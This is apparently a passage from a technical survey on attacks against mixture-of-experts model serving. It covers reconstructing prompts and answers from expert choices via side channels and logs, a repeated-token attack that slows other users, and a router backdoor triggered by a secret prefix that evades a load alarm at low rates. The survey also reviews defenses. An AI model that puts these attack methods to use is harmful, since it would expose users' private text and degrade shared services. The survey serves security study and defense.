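Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked how much of a text someone could reconstruct from expert choices alone. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 24 layers. Each layer picks 4 of 32 experts for each token, which allows 35,960 possible sets. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 17.6 bits, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimated that the choices across all layers carry at most 206 bits. The true figure is lower, because choices in different layers are correlated and depend on the context, but the upper bound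 is more than ten times what is needed.

Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text and trained decoders to predict the text from the list of chosen experts. A simple network that decoded one token at a time recovered 63.1% of tokens. A transformer that decoded 32-token sequences recovered 91.2% on text it hadn't seen, or about three mistakes per sequence. When they replaced some of the recorded choices with random experts, accuracy fell, but some of the text remained recoverable.

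The result is an upper range for an observer with a clean record of the expert choices. The decoder used the choices from all 24 layers and was trained on the same model it attacked. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test it on a different model or with some layers missing, and did not determine how accuracy changes for sequences of hundreds or thousands of tokens. They also assumed the attacker already had the expert choices and left open how to get them. One possibility they raise is a service that spreads a model over computers with different owners, where a dishonest owner would see the routing while helping to run the model.

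### Reading expert choices from the hardware

A side channel is a by-product of a computation, such as its timing or memory use, that reveals information about the data. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents four side channels for mixture-of-experts models. The attacker runs a program on the victim's machine. On a CPU, the program has to share a core with the model. On a GPU, it needs access to Nvidia's performance counters or to a shared model library.

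While the model reads the prompt, it groups the tokens by expert, so an observer learns only how many tokens each expert processes. While the model writes its answer, it handles one new token at a time, and an observer can learn exactly which experts ran for each one.

| Hardware | What the attacker measures | What it reveals | Agreement with the true routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | How heavily the model uses the processor's caches over time | Tokens per expert in the prompt | Correlation of 0.901 |
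| CPU | Which experts' memory loads quickly after the attacker has pushed it out | Experts for each output token | 99.2% |
| GPU | Number of threads that each expert uses | Tokens per expert in the prompt | Correlation of 0.993 |
| GPU | Which experts' addresses are still in the processor's address cache | Experts for each output token | 94.3% |

The attacker first runs the model on public or synthetic text, records the routing, and trains a classifier that maps the routing back to the text. Ding and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 64 experts per layer. They recovered 92.8% of the tokens in its answers through the CPU channel and 82.5% through the GPU channel. They recovered 93.6% with the true routing, so the CPU measurements lost very little. The mistakes often changed specific details, such as the year 1999 becoming 1989 in a reconstructed answer about Nvidia.

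For prompts, the attacker tried to identify which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health query mentioned. Using measurements from either the CPU or the GPU, the attacker was right 99.8% of the time on short prompts that followed a known template. Accuracy was 95.4% in tests with an unfamiliar template. On short prompts with free wording, it fell to 56.5%, even when the attacker had the true routing instead of hardware measurements. Random guessing would be right 0.86% of the time, so this is still far better than chance.

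The classifier was more accurate on models with more experts. On free-form short prompts, it identified the illness 74.4% of the time for Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 experts per layer, and 9.5% of the time for TinyMixtral, which has four. This helps explain an apparent conflict with Jiang and colleagues, who saw almost no difference between subjects in Mixtral's expert assignments. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, and a trained classifier can also combine differences across many layers that are too small to notice by eye. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can predict a prompt's task category with high accuracy from expert use in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer.

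The attacker also needs suitable training text. When Ding and colleagues trained a decoder for answers on one subject and tested it on another, it recovered between 67.8% and 86.3% of tokens. Training on all three of their datasets brought the figure back above 91% but took about 193 hours of running the model.

Other activity on the machine weakens the measurements. With three other programs running the same model, the attacker's accuracy in identifying experts fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. Ding and colleagues did not report reconstruction accuracy under these conditions. They tested single devices and left services that spread a model over many processors to future work. The shared batches that make the tie attack possible should make this attack harder on a large service, since the observer would see the experts of dozens of users mixed together.

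*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, 2025) describes another hardware channel. Some CPUs contain an AI accelerator that powers down parts of itself to save energy, and the resulting delays can reveal which experts a model used. An attack on confidential computing suggests that this kind of observation could expose the text itself. A confidential virtual machine encrypts a customer's work so that even the owner of the hardware cannot read it. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested what a dishonest owner could learn by watching which memory pages a language model read. The models tested had no experts, but the serving software skipped inactive neurons to save time, so memory use depended on the text. By monitoring 100 neurons in the first layer, the attack reconstructed prompts and answers almost word for word, scoring above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text that runs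 from 0 to 1.

They did not test a mixture-of-experts model, but an expert is a much larger target than a neuron. An expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 8.65 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it would fill roughly 4,200 memory pages, while a neuron in their models typically filled one or two. Encryption of this kind is therefore unlikely to hide the choice of experts from the machine's owner.

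### Logs, and what it costs to hide the routing

Operators may log routing themselves to monitor load or find faults. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, showed that such logs can expose a different secret, which is whether a particular text was in the data used to fine-tune a model. Their attacker sees token probabilities and routing logs and has the public model that the operator started from. The attacker fine-tunes copies of that model on similar data to learn how probabilities and routing differ between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not.

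The routing logs improved an attack that was already strong. For OLMoE fine-tuned on scientific papers, an attack using only the model's outputs identified 86.9% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Adding the routing logs raised the share identified to 95.3%. Across nine combinations of model and subject, the gain was between 2.7 and 9.4 percentage points. Freezing the router during fine-tuning didn't reduce the gain. Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the token representations, and that even an unchanged router's scores reflect some of that change.

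Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that operators handle logs of expert choices as carefully as the text itself. Adding noise to the logs is less attractive, because Tan and colleagues found that it reduced the extra leakage only to the extent that it made the logs less accurate.

Hardware channels are harder to close because the hardware does different work for different inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest restricting access to performance counters and precise timers, running experts in random order, and isolating shared hardware. They warn that strict isolation could slow a system down considerably, and they tested none of these measures. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest padding, or adding dummy work, so that busy and idle experts look alike.

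*CipherGenome* (2026) measures the effect of padding in a system that runs a genetics model on encrypted data. The component that distributes the work needs the number of tokens each expert receives. Using these counts over 1,024 tokens, a simple classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms a genome came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% by chance. Padding each layer to its busiest expert and handling tokens in blocks of 16 reduced the accuracy to 25.0%, while sending about 5% less data than the system's compact mode. Padding that removed the leak completely sent 2.71 times as much data as the compact mode. Full padding therefore loses much of what sparse routing saves.

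## Can one user's input slow the service for others?

One user's input can slow the service for others if the operator has spread the model's experts over several processors. Unlike the attacks in the last two sections, this one doesn't depend on expert caps or expert-choice routing, and it doesn't read or change anyone's answer. In the most detailed study, Huang and colleagues ran models on eight processors and filled half of each batch with attack prompts. The wait for the start of an answer grew by 7% to 65%, depending on the model.

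### Why a whole batch waits for one processor

Under expert parallelism, each processor sends its tokens to the processors that hold the chosen experts, which run them and send back the results. The next layer can't start until all the results have arrived, so the busiest processor determines how long the layer takes. If eight processors share 800 token assignments evenly, each handles 100. If one receives 400, the expert computation takes about four times as long, although the total amount of work is the same.

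Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ISER-MoE*, timed this step on eight Nvidia processors for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 384 experts per layer and k = 6. The step took roughly 513 + 1,051·R microseconds per layer, where R is the busiest processor's load divided by the average load. That is about 1.6 milliseconds at R = 1 and 2.6 milliseconds at R = 2.

The delay falls mainly on prefill, the phase in which the model reads the prompt. During prefill the model processes thousands of tokens at once, and computation is the bottleneck. While it writes the answer, it spends most of its time fetching data from memory, which largely hides uneven expert work, according to *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The attack therefore targets the time to first token, or how long a user waits before the answer begins. Many operators run the two phases on separate processors, which should shield users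 whose answers are already under way. The developers of vLLM recommend this partly because one prompt in prefill can otherwise hold up the whole group.

Ordinary text also loads experts unevenly, despite the load-balancing loss in training. Peng and colleagues measured an average R of 1.40 to 1.69 on five public workloads with eight processors, and 2.00 on random tokens not designed as an attack. The imbalance in a single layer can be much worse. In *CRAFT*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found an expert in one layer of DeepSeek-R1 with more than 27 times the average load on German documents. That model sends each token to k = 8 of 256 experts, so an expert that received every token would have 32 times the average load. The busiest expert was therefore processing over 84% of the tokens in those documents.

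### Why similar tokens pile up on the same experts

A router scores experts by multiplying a token's representation by a fixed matrix W, so the scores of two tokens with representations z and z′ differ by (z − z′)W. If the representations are nearly identical, this difference is too small to close the gap in score between the last expert selected and the first one left out, so both tokens go to the same k experts.

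Repeating one token produces such representations. The copies start out identical, and attention, which mixes each token with earlier ones, mainly mixes them with each other. The model's encoding of position still makes them differ slightly, but rarely enough to change which experts the router selects.

Huang and colleagues expressed the attacker's aim as minimising, across all layers, the variance

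D(H) = (1/N) Σ ‖h_i − h̄‖²,

where h_i is the representation of token i in a prompt of N tokens and h̄ is their average. Solving this directly takes white-box access. Repetition is an approximation that takes none, and it was reliable in their tests. On Mixtral and Qwen3-30B, the concentration stayed about the same for prompts of 100 to 16,384 tokens and under five different system prompts (the operator's standing instructions). They also scanned the models' vocabularies and found that nearly any token works.

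### The worst case

Huang and colleagues give the largest possible imbalance as

min(k, E_d) / (k/D),

where D is the number of processors and E_d the number of experts on each. The numerator is the most experts that a token can use on one processor, and the denominator is each processor's even share. Since E_d = n/D for a layer with n experts, the formula simplifies to the smaller of D and n/k.

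The last column below assumes instead that each layer's experts are assigned to processors at random. It gives the average load on the busiest processor when every token is routed to the same k experts.

| Experts per layer | k | Processors | Experts on each | Worst case | Average under random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Mixtral) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 8 (Mixtral) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
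| 8 (Mixtral) | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 128 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 128 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 4.0 |

With two processors, Mixtral's two overloaded experts may be on different processors, in which case nobody waits. With eight, each processor holds one expert, so two processors do all the work and each always has four times the average load. A model with 128 experts reaches its worst case, eight times the average load, only if all eight chosen experts share a processor, which almost never happens by chance.

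The delays add up over dozens of layers, and a blind attacker's good luck in one layer may offset bad luck in another. The average delay is therefore a better guide than the worst case to what such an attacker can expect.

### Delays in the tests

Huang and colleagues chose 13 models from their survey of 139 configurations and served them with vLLM in batches of 16,384 tokens. They replaced half or all of the ordinary requests with attack prompts and compared the times with those for ordinary requests alone. The figures below are for eight processors.

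| Models | Time in expert layers, all attack prompts | Time to first token, half attack prompts | Time to first token, all attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B and three variants | 2.68–3.12× | 1.44–1.65× | 2.14–2.48× |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.11× | 1.50× | 1.91× |
| Kimi-Linear (two versions) | 1.48–1.51× | 1.10–1.12× | 1.28–1.29× |
| Qwen3-30B (three versions) | 1.69–1.91× | 1.12–1.13× | 1.20–1.22× |
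| gpt-oss (20b and 120b) | 1.35–1.46× | 1.07–1.08× | 1.20–1.22× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.95× | 1.10× | 1.20× |

The abstract's slowdown range of 20% to 148% covers all 13 models when every prompt in the batch is an attack prompt. The introduction gives a different range, 1.29 to 2.48 times, for "models such as Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B". The upper figure is right for Mixtral, but the lower one matches only the base version of Kimi-Linear. Qwen3-30B was slowed by a factor of 1.20 to 1.22.

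The figures for half-and-half batches better measure harm to people in the same batch, because a batch of only attack prompts contains no ordinary users and harms others by making their requests queue behind it. Half a batch is also a large share for one attacker on a busy service, and Huang and colleagues didn't test smaller shares. For Mixtral on eight processors, if ordinary tokens spread evenly, a share α of attack tokens puts 1 + 3α times the even load on the busiest processors, which is 2.5 times at one half but only 1.3 times at one tenth.

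Operators often promise that 99% of requests will get a first token within some limit. Huang and colleagues report that the attack raises the share of late requests from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%, but they calculated these figures and did not observe them. They assumed that waiting times follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the attack multiplies every wait by m, the share of requests still on time is

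Φ(2.326 − ln m / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how much waits vary. They took σ from the prompt lengths in two collections of real requests. The 13.6% is for Mixtral with m = 2.48 and the less variable collection (σ = 0.74). With the more variable one (σ = 1.65), the same delay makes only 3.8% of requests late. The 1.4% is for Qwen3-30B with the more variable collection.

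The calculation probably overstates the harm, because it assumes that the attack never pauses and that every ordinary request is delayed as much as a batch made up entirely of attack requests. With the delays for batches that are half attack requests, the same formula gives 1.1% to 5.0%.

Huang and colleagues also sent 100 attack prompts and 100 ordinary ones, each 20,000 tokens long, to each of eight commercial services. The attack prompts took 1.9 to 7.1 times as long on average to get a first token. The researchers kept the request rate low to avoid disrupting the services and could time only their own requests, so the test doesn't show that any other customer waited longer. Routing may not explain the whole difference. The attack slowed gpt-oss-20b by a factor of 3.7 on the commercial service but 1.2 in the laboratory, and the services' hardware and settings are unknown.

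### Moving experts to safer places

The attacker is limited mainly by not knowing which processor holds which expert. Huang and colleagues studied how much an operator could gain by exploiting this. For each expert, they counted the vocabulary tokens that, when repeated, have more than 90% of their copies routed to that expert. They then assigned the experts to processors one at a time, starting with the highest count. Each expert went to the processor with the lowest total count among those that still had room.

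They compared this with the Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB), a widely used tool from DeepSeek that rearranges experts according to recent traffic. They first gave EPLB only ordinary requests, then a mixture that included the attack. The test simulated where tokens would go and did not measure delays. Dividing the published scores by k/n, the score for perfectly even routing, gives the busiest processor's load as a multiple of its even share.

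| Model | Processors | EPLB, ordinary traffic | EPLB, after seeing the attack | Placement designed against the attack | Best possible without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mixtral | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
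| Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

EPLB tuned on ordinary traffic did about as well against the attack as random placement would. The experts that receive repeated tokens are often not the ones that ordinary text uses most, so the tuning traffic gave no indication that they should be separated.

The purpose-built placement came close to the best possible result, which is the larger of 1 and D/k. An overloaded expert receives every token, and moving it to another processor doesn't split its work. With k = 8 and eight processors, each of the eight overloaded experts can have its own processor, which balances the load. With 32 processors, 24 are idle. Llama 4 Scout has k = 1, so one processor does all the work wherever the expert is placed.

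An operator could also reject repetitive prompts. Huang and colleagues used a separate language model to measure the perplexity of different texts, which is lower when text is more predictable. It averaged 1.1 to 2.0 for attack prompts, 3.8 to 11.8 for computer code and 9.4 or more for natural text. They consider a filter impractical because it might block legitimate code and would need a second model on every request. But the averages for attack prompts and code don't overlap, and counting distinct tokens would not require a second model. It is unclear whether such a filter would stop an attacker who used less obviously repetitive input.

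### Copying the busy experts

Copying an expert splits its work among the copies. They have the same weights, so the answer doesn't depend on which one a token uses. EPLB can copy experts as well as move them, but Huang and colleagues report no test results with duplicated experts.

vLLM's version of EPLB records each expert's load over a sliding window and, at a set interval, computes a new arrangement and moves the weights. The arrangement is fixed between updates, which may be ten minutes apart, and traffic can change faster than that. *vExpert* (2026) notes that a placement balanced for one workload can quickly become unbalanced for another. Wei and colleagues rebalanced with EPLB every 50 batches on 64 processors and found that outdated statistics sometimes made the imbalance worse. An attacker can also switch to a different repeated token, which overloads different experts.

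Copies of experts take up memory that could otherwise hold users' conversations. EPLB reserves room for at least one extra expert per layer on every processor, or 60 per processor for Kimi K2. Zhao and colleagues found that going beyond 16 copies per layer barely improved load balance. They gave each layer only as many copies as helped it, and raised throughput by an average of 14% over EPLB.

Several systems from 2026 balance each batch separately, after the router has chosen the experts but before they run. In the system of Wei and colleagues, the processors count the tokens for each expert, copy the busiest experts to processors with spare time, and divide the tokens among the copies. This reduced the imbalance from 1.30–4.01 to 1.01–1.04, and prompt reading reached about 94% of the speed of perfectly even routing. The system needs hardware that links dozens of processors at high speed,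 because the copied experts' weights must arrive while the layer is running.

Peng and colleagues used the network switch to send one copy to several processors at once. In a replay of recorded traffic, this reduced average imbalance on eight processors from 1.44 to 1.006. A fixed arrangement with the same number of extra slots reduced it to between 1.06 and 1.07, so most of the gain on ordinary traffic doesn't require balancing every batch. But a fixed arrangement relies on past traffic, which is a poor guide to traffic during an attack.

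A server can also balance load with less overhead by leaving the weights where they are. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two such methods for SGLang, another widely used serving program. LPLB finds the best way to divide each batch's tokens among existing copies of the experts. It raised throughput by 0.8% to 7.3% when there were copies to choose from and lowered it by 1.0% to 1.6% when there were none. Waterfill moves the shared expert's work to less busy processors, which raised throughput by 1.5% to 4.7% on the same model. It can use the time other processors would spend waiting for an overloaded routed expert, but it can't move any of that expert's tokens elsewhere.

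None of these systems was tested against an attacker. Balancing each batch should help a great deal because it responds to the load that has arrived, but the number of copies is limited. In the design of Peng and colleagues, a processor can offload at most four experts per layer. If all six experts that an attack activates in DeepSeek-V4-Pro sat on one of eight processors, that processor would keep at least two of them, and its load would fall from 8 times the even share to about 2.7 times at best. An attacker who doesn't control the placement would very rarely find all six on the same processor.

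Capping the load would directly limit the wait. He et al. propose capping each processor's total load, which drops fewer tokens than capping each expert's. But under any shared cap, users' tokens again compete for places, which lets one user affect another's answer.

### Removing the element of chance

An attacker who supplies the model can choose which experts to overload. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious publisher changes only the router's weights and releases the model for others to run. When a secret trigger precedes a prompt, the altered router sends the prompt's tokens to a few experts on the same processor. Unlike attacks that use repetitive prompts, this one works with ordinary text, so a filter for repetition wouldn't catch it.

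Training the router to favour the target experts after the trigger failed, because it sent all tokens to them whether or not the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues solved this in three stages. They first lowered the routing mass that ordinary text gives to the target experts, then trained the router to raise it when the trigger is present, and finally brought the router's behaviour on ordinary text closer to that of the original. On three models, 92.3% to 95.6% of the assignments for triggered prompts went to the target experts.

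Zhang and colleagues served Mixtral on four processors and sent it only triggered prompts. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 1.43 times as long for a first token as under ordinary traffic, and throughput fell by 14%. The busiest processor received about 3.8 times its even share, close to the worst case of 4. The attack works only if the publisher knows how the operator will place the experts and the operator never moves them. The researchers assumed that experts are assigned to processors in numerical order, the default in vLLM and SGLang when EPLB is off.

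The altered model shows some signs of tampering. Mixtral's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 9.1 to 12.2, although its accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also tested an alarm that goes off when one processor receives more than 1.3 times the average load over 24 prompts. It detected the attack when at least 20% of prompts carried the trigger but missed it at 10%. After an alarm, retraining the router on ordinary text for 2.8 hours brought the target experts' share back to normal.

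The 1.3 threshold suited Mixtral on four processors, where ordinary traffic scored 1.04, but it might raise constant false alarms on larger systems. Peng and colleagues found an average of 1.44 per layer for ordinary mixed traffic on eight processors, though adding up the load over all layers would smooth out some of the imbalance.

### Spreading experts widely

Operators have good reasons to accept this exposure. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each fill more than eight 80-gigabyte processors, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Spreading the experts out frees memory on each processor and lets each expert process tokens in larger, more efficient batches. DeepSeek spreads the model over 32 processors to read prompts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per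 second for each eight-processor machine in a cluster of 96 processors.

The attack gets stronger as the experts spread out. For Qwen3-30B with all-attack batches, the time to first token grew by these factors:

| Processors | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1.14× | 1.19× | 1.22× | 1.76× | 2.15× |

The jump between 8 and 16 processors coincides with the move from one machine to two, so slower connections between machines may account for part of it.

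Ordinary load imbalance also grows with the number of processors. Peng and colleagues measured an average imbalance of 1.20 on four processors and 2.24 on 24 with the same mixed traffic. When the experts are spread over more processors, each processor has fewer lightly used experts to offset a busy one.

Huang and colleagues recommend that operators limit how widely they spread experts until better balancing is available. That is reasonable for a model the size of Mixtral, which fits on a few processors. For the largest models, it could sacrifice much of the efficiency of expert parallelism, and balancing each batch looks more promising. On ordinary traffic, batch balancing kept the average imbalance at 1.02 even on 24 processors, but the same systems have yet to be tested on batches designed to defeat them.

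## Do running services meet the conditions for cross-user attacks?

Only the cross-user attack that causes delay, one of the three, clearly fits the way operators are known to serve mixture-of-experts models. Changing another user's answer requires a shared cap on expert capacity, and vLLM and SGLang appear to run without one. Leaking another user's prompt requires expert-choice routing, but the open models listed in the first section all use token-choice. Much less is known about closed services, because outsiders can't see whether they cap expert capacity or which routing method they use.

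### How open software handles a busy expert

Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers train and deploy many models with the order-dependent routing their attack exploits. In 2025, He and colleagues wrote that existing models often keep every token at inference. The claims may differ mainly because of training, since He and colleagues list Switch Transformers and DeepSeek-V2 among the models whose developers dropped tokens during training. Hayes and colleagues name no running service with a cap on tokens per expert, and their attack failed on Mixtral's default code, which has no cap.

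The documentation for vLLM supports He and colleagues. Red Hat (2025) describes how vLLM runs DeepSeek-style models, which it says include gpt-oss-20b. The router picks the experts and their weights, the experts run, and vLLM sums their outputs and adds the shared expert's output. None of these steps drops a token. vLLM's guide for operators, *Expert Parallel Deployment*, lists seven settings for the load balancer, and none limits how many tokens an expert may take. The guide may leave some settings out, so this does not prove that vLLM has no such limit.

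Timings are also evidence that vLLM did not cap each expert's load at 1.5 times the even share. When Huang and colleagues served Mixtral with vLLM, with each expert on its own processor, attack prompts made the expert layers take about three times as long. Such a cap would have kept any processor from falling that far behind.

In SGLang, the balancer that divides an expert's tokens among its copies must place all of them. LMSYS enforces this with a constraint that the loads on the copies add up to the expert's full load. Other users' tokens influence which copy a token goes to, but the copies are identical, so this affects only rounding.

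The evidence for Llama 4 is less direct. PyTorch describes routines that list the tokens to be processed in an array with K × T entries, one for each of the K experts that each of the T tokens selects. That array has room for every assignment, which suggests that the routines drop no tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, He and colleagues report that the developers run duplicates of busy experts at inference and so don't need to drop tokens.

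Expert-choice routing is harder to find in use. Yona and colleagues had to add it to Mixtral before they could attack it. It also suits chatbots badly, because the routing of each token depends on later tokens, which a chatbot has not yet generated. A developer could avoid this problem by letting each expert choose among the single tokens that different conversations add at the same moment. But users would then compete with one another for experts, which the leak requires. It is unknown whether any closed service routes tokens this way.

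### A speed-up that would bring the problem back

The uncapped design wastes time when one expert is overloaded, so He and colleagues propose "capacity-aware inference" to recover that time. They cap each expert's load at γ times the even share and offer two ways to handle the overflow.

Token Drop discards the excess tokens, starting with those that have the lowest gate weights. Each processor does this for its own part of the batch before sending any tokens to the experts. Expanded Drop also tries to fill idle places by letting each token use extra experts on its own processor if they have room, so some tokens end up with more than k experts.

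The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Model | γ | No cap | Token Drop | Expanded Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.5 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2.0 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| OLMoE | 2.0 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 63.2 |

These losses are small, and Expanded Drop ran Mixtral 1.85 times as fast as the uncapped version. Some losses were larger than the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 66.4 to 62.7 with Token Drop and to 64.1 with Expanded Drop. With the looser cap on each processor's total load, a Qwen3 model scored 74.8, compared with 75.6 without a cap, and ran 1.31 times as fast.

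Both methods make one user's result depend on another user's input. Suppose an expert has three places, and the tokens routed to it have gate weights of 0.70, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20. The victim's token, at 0.40, gets a place. If an attacker adds two tokens with weights of 0.80 and 0.60, the expert keeps the tokens at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the victim's token loses its place regardless of its position in the batch.

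Expanded Drop reduces the loss, because a displaced token may find a substitute expert on its own processor. Unlike Token Drop, it also makes a token's output depend on spare places in experts the router didn't originally choose. A victim's token might keep both of its chosen experts and gain a third that has spare places. If an attacker's tokens take those places, the victim's token loses the third expert and its output changes, even though it keeps both of its original experts.

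An attacker needs a smaller share of the batch when the model is sparser. An expert has room for a fraction γk/n of the tokens on a processor, which is 37.5% for Mixtral at γ = 1.5 and about 19% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite at γ = 2. An attacker would need these shares to fill an otherwise unused expert. Ordinary tokens already take some of the places, so the attacker would often need less, provided the attacker's tokens outrank the victim's. On OLMoE, Token Drop removed 12% of the tokens with no attacker present, so other users' ordinary tokens would already affect which tokens are dropped.

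Images complicate this because each can add hundreds of tokens. One test query had 576 image tokens and 31 text tokens. On one image benchmark, He and colleagues got better results by dropping image tokens before any text. That rule would stop an attacker's images from displacing another user's text, but it would leave other users' images exposed.

He et al. released their code and tested the method's speed in Megatron-LM, a framework for training large models. Those tests don't show that any service has adopted the method.

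### Rounding links users more weakly

Even without a cap, rounding can let one user's requests affect another's output when they share a batch, as Kadadekar's tests on dense models suggested. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

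Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces nondeterminism to changes in batch size. A processor may split a long sum among several cores when the batch is small and keep it on one core when the batch is large, which changes the order of the additions and slightly alters the result. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also calls varying batch size the largest source of nondeterminism. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the processors as causes, and finds that reasoning models are affected most because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

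Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick its most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the team changed the calculations so that the order of addition didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

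That last result is also indirect evidence about caps. Qwen3-235B sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. If many copies of the question ran in step, their tokens all went to the same eight experts, and each of those experts received 16 times its even share. Almost any cap would then have dropped tokens from some copies but not others. This inference depends on the copies having run together, which is uncertain because Thinking Machines Lab doesn't give the batch sizes.

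Rounding error is of little use to an attacker. In most matrix multiplication libraries, the result for one input depends on the size of the batch but not on the content or position of the other inputs. An attacker could change the batch size by sending more requests, but the wording of those requests would have no effect, and the attacker couldn't choose the direction of the error. Rounding tends to matter where the model was nearly undecided. The overflow attack, by contrast, searched for inputs that pushed the output in the desired direction, and it overturned a lead of about six percentage points (roughly 26% for "2" against 20% for "1").

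Mixture-of-experts models may be slightly more exposed than dense ones. Each expert processes only the tokens sent to it, so its batch size depends on what other users wrote. An attacker could in principle change that batch size through the wording of their requests as well as the volume. This follows from how expert routing works, but Thinking Machines Lab did not test it.

Removing the rounding differences slows inference. In a test with a smaller dense model, Qwen3-8B, on one processor, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard vLLM and 42 seconds with the best batch-independent version, which Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising. Such a version would not protect users from a capped expert, because a cap changes which experts run, not the order of the additions.

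For sensitive requests, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the batch twice in different orders and investigating if the victim's answer changes significantly. Reordering a batch of the same size leaves most rounding unchanged, so a large change would suggest that a cap caused it. This check would miss an attack on the methods of He and colleagues, because batch order makes no difference in them.

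Rounding also makes a cap hard to detect from outside. A customer who repeats a question to a closed service and gets different answers can't tell whether an expert was full or the server was just busier. Huang and colleagues timed commercial services and found that they responded more slowly to repetitive prompts. This is easier to explain if the services had no tight cap, but other causes could account for some of the delay.

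### Getting into the victim's batch

Users of a busy service normally share batches with strangers, but it is much harder for an attacker to share a batch with a particular target at the right moment and with enough tokens. Hayes and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker's inputs will always join the target's. Hayes and colleagues, Yona and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all placed the attacker's inputs in the batch by hand in their laboratory tests, so none of these studies measured how often an attacker would share a batch with the target on a live service.

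The attack also determines where the attacker's requests must run. In vLLM's example for DeepSeek-V3, each of eight processors handles its own requests in the attention layers, while all eight share the expert layers. Requests meant to cause delay can run on any of the eight, or even in an earlier batch than the victim's. Under capacity-aware inference, where each processor applies the cap to its own tokens, the attacker's requests have to run on the same processor as the victim's.

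Suppose a service runs 100 such groups of processors and sends each request to one of them at random. An attacker who sends 100 requests at the same moment as the victim's has a 63% chance of placing at least one in the victim's group, and 300 requests raise the chance to 95%. But one request in the group is rarely enough. To make up half the tokens in every group, as in the delay tests, the attacker would have to send as many tokens as all the other customers combined. An attacker with no particular victim in mind could send fewer tokens and affect whichever customers share a group with them.

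The model reads a prompt in one or a few steps, so an attacker has little time to interfere. It writes the answer over many steps, which gives an attacker's requests more chances to overlap with it. But each conversation then adds only one token per step, so filling an expert would take many simultaneous conversations. Running the two phases on separate processors further limits which requests can be processed together.

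The table shows the state of each condition as of October 2026.

| Attack | Condition | Documented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | Users share a cap on expert capacity | Mixtral's default code has no cap, and the vLLM and SGLang documentation describes none | Closed services, and operators who add capacity-aware inference |
| Changed answers | The attacker's tokens reach the full expert first or have higher gate weights | Servers routinely batch strangers together | How often an attacker could get enough tokens into the right batch |
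| Changed answers | The attacker sees the model's scores for the victim's next token, or prepares an attack that works without them | One prepared attack changed the answer to one of two other prompts | Success on ordinary prompts |
| Leaked prompts | Experts choose among different users' tokens | The open models in the first section use token-choice | Closed models |
| Leaked prompts | The same secret prompt runs in many batches, in an order the attacker controls | Researchers arranged this themselves | Whether applications with fixed instructions come close |
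| Leaked prompts | The attacker has the weights, and the model has few layers | Open weights are easy to get, but the published search is infeasible for all of Mixtral's layers | Whether a much cheaper search exists |
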